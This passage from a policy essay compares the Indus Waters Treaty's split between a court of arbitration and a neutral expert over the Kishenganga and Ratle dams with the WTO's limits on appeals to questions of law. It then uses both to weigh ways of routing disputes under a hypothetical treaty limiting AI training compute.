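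The second case concerned India's plan to divert water from the Kishenganga, a tributary of the Jhelum, to generate power. In March 2009 Pakistan's commissioner sorted the open questions himself, into three technical ones for an expert and two legal ones for a court. India replied that neither referral was warranted yet. In May 2010 Pakistan took the two legal questions to a court of arbitration. The first was whether India could divert the river. The second was whether, when there was no emergency, India could lower the reservoir into its "dead storage", the water that operators normally leave in place. India argued that the second question belonged to an expert.

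The court disagreed in February 2013. It held that it could hear a question unless someone had actually requested an expert, and nobody had. It also said that whether the treaty permits emptying a reservoir and how to design a sound plant may be related questions, but that this does not make them a "single composite issue" for one forum. An expert would have to send back any contested legal issue outside the technical list. The court allowed India to divert the river but required it to keep a minimum amount of water in the reservoir. The final award that December also required India to release at least nine cubic metres per second downstream.

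### Seven points, two bodies

That left four questions about Kishenganga, and by then Pakistan had similar objections to Ratle, a larger plant India planned on the Chenab. In July 2015 Pakistan asked India to join it in appointing an expert, but India refused. In February 2016 Pakistan withdrew the request and said the issues were "substantially, if not predominantly, legal in nature".

India objected that Pakistan had asked the same questions in its earlier and later letters, and that seven months could not turn technical questions into legal ones. The questions were the same and seemed technical, but the commission's discussions had shown that the two sides answered them differently because they were measuring against different limits. Pakistan's commissioner had told a meeting in 2013 that the two countries' interpretations of the pondage rules led to "widely divergent" results.

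Pakistan requested arbitration on 19 August 2016. On 4 October India asked the World Bank, which had helped broker the treaty, to appoint an expert. The two requests covered much the same seven points. Six were the same three points for each of the two plants: its pondage and turbine intake position, its low-level outlets, and its gated spillways. The seventh was the freeboard at Ratle.

The wording differed most on pondage. Pakistan asked whether India's "method of calculations" broke the treaty, and India asked whether the pondage was within the permitted maximum. Pakistan's question sounds legal and India's sounds technical, but answering India's requires choosing a method for calculating the maximum. According to Sanan, Pakistan complained that India had copied its dispute and deliberately removed the parts that needed a legal decision.

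A simplified example shows how much the method can matter. Suppose a river delivers a steady 100 cubic metres per second. If the turbines use 300, the plant can run for eight hours a day and must store the river's flow for the other sixteen:

100 × 16 × 3,600 = 5.76 million cubic metres

If the turbines use 150 cubic metres per second, the plant runs for sixteen hours and stores water for eight, which comes to 2.88 million cubic metres, double the storage with the smaller turbines. The river data are the same in both cases. Whether India may assume the bigger turbines and the shorter working day depends on what the treaty allows.

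Each country also stood to gain from the forum it chose. Pakistan wanted principles that would apply to every later Indian plant, and India already had an expert's decision that supported its method. India had earlier refused an expert when Pakistan wanted one.

The World Bank paused both appointments in December 2016 to give the two governments time to settle. They didn't, and in October 2022 the Bank let both processes go ahead. It appointed a French engineer, Michel Lino, as neutral expert. The court began work with five members because India refused to name the two it was entitled to.

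### Both bodies say yes

India did not take part in the court's proceedings but sent the World Bank a letter of objections. The court treated the letter as raising six objections and rejected them all in July 2023. One of India's arguments was that the court could not rule on its own competence. The treaty gives the court that power, but it also lets the expert decide whether a difference falls within the expert's list, and it doesn't specify whose view prevails if both accept the same case.

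Much of the award is about dates. Pakistan withdrew its request for an expert in February 2016, and India acknowledged the withdrawal. On 11 August, India announced that it intended to make its own request, but the procedure then allows two weeks for a joint statement of the points of difference. India made its request to the two governments on 6 September, 18 days after Pakistan had started the arbitration. The court held that this was too late to stop the case.

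The court had a good practical reason for requiring an actual request, since a state could otherwise block arbitration by insisting that a matter belonged to an expert and then never asking for one. But on this interpretation, the same seven points would have gone to Lino first if India had made a valid request before 19 August, so the route depended on the date of a request, whatever the points were about.

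In January 2025 Lino upheld his competence too. Pakistan took part in his proceedings and asked him to treat the points as disputes, or failing that to wait for the court, or at least to proceed within limits. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Neutral Expert Issues Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to his Competence* (2025) reports that he found all the points to be on the list of matters he could decide. He considered the questions of interpretation they raised "incidental", reasoning that he could not decide technical matters without interpreting the treaty. He also declined to wait, because nothing in the treaty ruled out parallel proceedings and the court's answers to its more general questions would not fully resolve his.

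Lino was right that an engineer who isn't allowed to interpret the criteria for a dam can't apply them. But "incidental" covers very different amounts of interpretation. Reading a clear limit to measure a dam against it is incidental to the measuring, but choosing between two methods that give very different limits may be most of the decision.

The split also left the court with wider legal power than Lino but without his access to the disputed plants. Lino spent nine days in June 2024 visiting Kishenganga and Ratle. The court had wanted to see them too, but without India's cooperation it visited only a plant on the Pakistani side. Sanan warns that this may affect the evidence available to the court.

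### From abeyance to a ban on concrete

Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April 2025. The next day India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended its alleged support for cross-border terrorism. India also cited population changes, its need for clean energy, and Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate. The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) notes that India did not invoke the Vienna Convention's rules on suspending treaties.

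In that June award, the court held that abeyance had not ended its powers, so the seven points still had to be classified. It reasoned that the treaty stays in force until both governments end it by another treaty, and that events after the start of a case can't remove a court's competence. It relied partly on a 1972 International Court of Justice decision in a case between the same two countries. If a state could escape a court by declaring a treaty suspended, the court could never test whether the suspension was valid. India replied that it did not recognise the court or its decisions, according to Dawn's *Govt hails Hague court’s award*.

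In August 2025 the court interpreted the design rules in general terms, holding that India must "let flow" the western rivers and that the exceptions for power plants are narrow. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* adds that India must follow the treaty's own criteria even where engineering "best practices" would suggest another design. That limits what an expert can decide from professional knowledge alone. *The Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration between India and Pakistan* (Pratap, 2026) reports that the court considered its awards and the expert's decisions binding within their respective domains. The two governments can still disagree about the boundary between those domains.

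The court returned to pondage in May 2026. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), India must base its calculation on a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projection of the plant's turbines and working hours. In the simplified example, India could not assume the larger turbines merely to justify more storage. The ruling settled one question of meaning but raised the factual question of whether each projection is realistic. Engineers are better placed than lawyers to judge this, because it depends on river data and the demand for electricity.

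Meanwhile India went on building Ratle. Only a court of arbitration can order interim measures under the treaty, but much of the evidence about the construction schedule was in the expert's confidential file. Pakistan asked for permission to use 50 documents from that file. The Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 22* (2026) said that a court protecting an expert's proceedings would inevitably need material from them. It suggested that the expert could release some documents on condition that others were released with them, so that no one could mislead the court with selective extracts.

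The court ruled on 31 August 2026 that the treaty was still binding. Ahmed and Saaliq (2026) report in *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* that the court also barred India from pouring concrete at Ratle above specified levels until 90 days after the expert's decision, expected in July 2027. The two proceedings had therefore begun to complement each other, with the court trying to stop India from finishing the dam before the expert could rule on it.

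In a statement quoted by ThePrint, India rejected the award from what it called an "illegally constituted" court. Raj (2026), in *India rejects Indus water ruling*, adds that India would not let this or any later ruling influence its projects. In October Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) described India's terms as unchanged. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's registry page, *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*, still listed Lino's case as pending in July 2026, with a newly revised timetable. Ten years after the two requests, neither body had decided whether either dam's design complies with the treaty.

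### Appeals on law only

The World Trade Organization (WTO) tried to avoid rival proceedings by having its two bodies act in sequence. A panel first establishes the facts of a trade dispute and applies the agreements to them. The losing government may then appeal to the Appellate Body, but Article 17.6 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules limits appeals to issues of law and the panel's legal interpretations. The Appellate Body spent more than twenty years trying to apply that limit.

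The WTO Appellate Body explained its approach in 1998, in a case about Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Whether an event happened and how much weight a piece of evidence deserves are questions of fact. Whether the facts are consistent with a treaty provision is a question of law. The Indus treaty does not classify that question. The Appellate Body's classification opens most of a panel's conclusions to appeal, since a panel usually ends by comparing the facts with a provision.

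Governments could still challenge a panel's factual findings indirectly. Article 11 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding requires a panel to make an "objective assessment" of the facts, and the Appellate Body held that whether a panel had done so was a legal question. A government that disliked a finding could therefore argue that the panel had ignored evidence. The Appellate Body said that it would not interfere lightly, but such claims became common.

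The United States and the Appellate Body also disagreed about whether the meaning of a national law is a question of fact. To decide whether a country's customs law breaks a trade agreement, a panel must first work out what that law means. The United States argued that this was a fact, because the law was part of what the accused state had done. The Appellate Body reviewed panels' findings on it anyway, treating them as part of the legal assessment. Both descriptions are reasonable, as one would expect from Allen and Pardo's argument about law and fact. American officials listed the Appellate Body's review of these findings among their reasons for blocking new appointments to it.

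A Canadian complaint about Australia's ban on fresh salmon, also decided in 1998, shows the risk of finding facts before settling the legal question. The Appellate Body found that the panel had examined the wrong measure, a requirement to heat-treat the fish instead of the import ban itself. To decide one of Canada's claims against the ban, the Appellate Body needed to know whether a milder measure would have protected Australian fish well enough. The panel had not made the findings needed to answer that, and the Appellate Body had no power to send the case back. It left the claim undecided, and Canada had to pursue it in later proceedings.

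### Routing two AI verdicts

Suppose that Arland's verifier reports that Belmark's laboratory exceeded the limit of 10²⁵ training operations, and Belmark's verifier reports that it did not. The treaty provides for engineers who can inspect the chip records and a tribunal that can say which operations count. Its drafters could route the dispute in four ways, and a mistake costs something different under each:

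| Design | A purely factual dispute reaches the tribunal first | A purely interpretive dispute reaches the engineers first |
|---|---|---|
| One body with two chambers | The file moves to the other chamber | The file moves to the other chamber |
| Facts first | Does not arise | The engineers confirm figures that both sides already accept |
| Meaning first | The tribunal settles a point that nobody disputes, while evidence may disappear | Does not arise |
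| A gatekeeper | The tribunal returns the case and loses some months | The engineers return the case, or choose a reading without saying so |

A fixed order avoids a fight over classification, but it wastes time on disputes of the other kind. Let an inquiry by the engineers take *F* months and end the dispute with probability *p*, and let a ruling by the tribunal take *M* months and end it with probability *q*. The expected times are:

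Facts first: F + (1 − p)M

Meaning first: M + (1 − q)F

To end the dispute sooner on average, the parties should start with the body that has the better chance of ending it per month of work. Suppose an inquiry into the facts takes twelve months and has a 60 per cent chance of ending the dispute, while a ruling on the treaty's meaning takes six months and has a 40 per cent chance. Starting with the inquiry, and seeking a ruling only if the inquiry fails, takes 14.4 months on average, while the reverse order takes 13.2. The swap test could improve the estimate of the inquiry's chances in a particular case. If exchanging the verifiers' findings never changes either verdict, the chance that an inquiry will end the dispute is close to zero.

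The formula leaves out the risk that factual evidence will disappear while the treaty's text stays the same. A data centre may overwrite its logs within a year, so a treaty that settles meaning before facts should still require the laboratory to preserve its records from the first day. Settling meaning first does help where secrecy is the main obstacle, because a tribunal can rule on synthetic data without inspecting a laboratory.

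Whichever body goes first, the second may lack something it needs. Engineers who don't know the counting rule may fail to record whether the laboratory published its practice problems, just as the salmon panel had not made the findings that the appeal required. A tribunal that rules first may choose a standard such as "realistic", which then needs its own inquiry. Letting each body send a narrow question back to the other would solve this, but the WTO's rules did not allow it on appeal.

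Misclassifying a dispute does little harm when a single body has two chambers. The weakness of this design is that governments must accept both chambers or neither. Belmark might admit engineers who count operations but refuse a tribunal that could rule against its other laboratories. If both belonged to one institution, Belmark could end up refusing the engineers too. India boycotted the court but let the expert into its plants, so having two separate bodies preserved access to some of the evidence.

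A gatekeeper would decide case by case who should settle a dispute. The two governments could start by writing a joint statement of the facts they both accept, with each verifier's findings and interpretation of the treaty attached. The gatekeeper would then send disputed facts to the engineers and disagreements about the treaty's wording to the tribunal. The Indus treaty calls for a similar report, in which its commissioners list the points on which they agree and disagree, but India and Pakistan never produced one for these seven points. The gatekeeper would therefore need the power to write the statement from the verifiers' reports if the governments missed a deadline.

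Such a statement can be wrong even when both sides sign it. Belmark might concede that generating its synthetic data took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations because it expects to win on the counting rule and the concession keeps inspectors away from a larger run it never declared. Arland should be free to reopen an agreed fact if new evidence appears.

The gatekeeper's decision would also have to bind both bodies, or each could rule that it has jurisdiction, as happened on the Indus. That makes a mistaken decision more serious. When the gatekeeper can't tell whether a question is factual or interpretive, it is safer to send any question involving a disputed treaty term to the tribunal and have engineers advise it. A tribunal's miscount of one laboratory's operations affects one case, whereas governments may cite a doubtful interpretation adopted by engineers for years, as India did after Baglihar.

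None of these designs helps if the accused state can finish the disputed work while others argue about which procedure applies. A dam takes years to build, yet the Indus court did not order its limits on concrete until a decade after Pakistan first asked for interim measures. A training run on 20,000 chips can finish in twelve days. Whoever receives the complaint first should therefore be able to order a temporary halt and make a laboratory keep its records before anyone has decided what kind of dispute it is.
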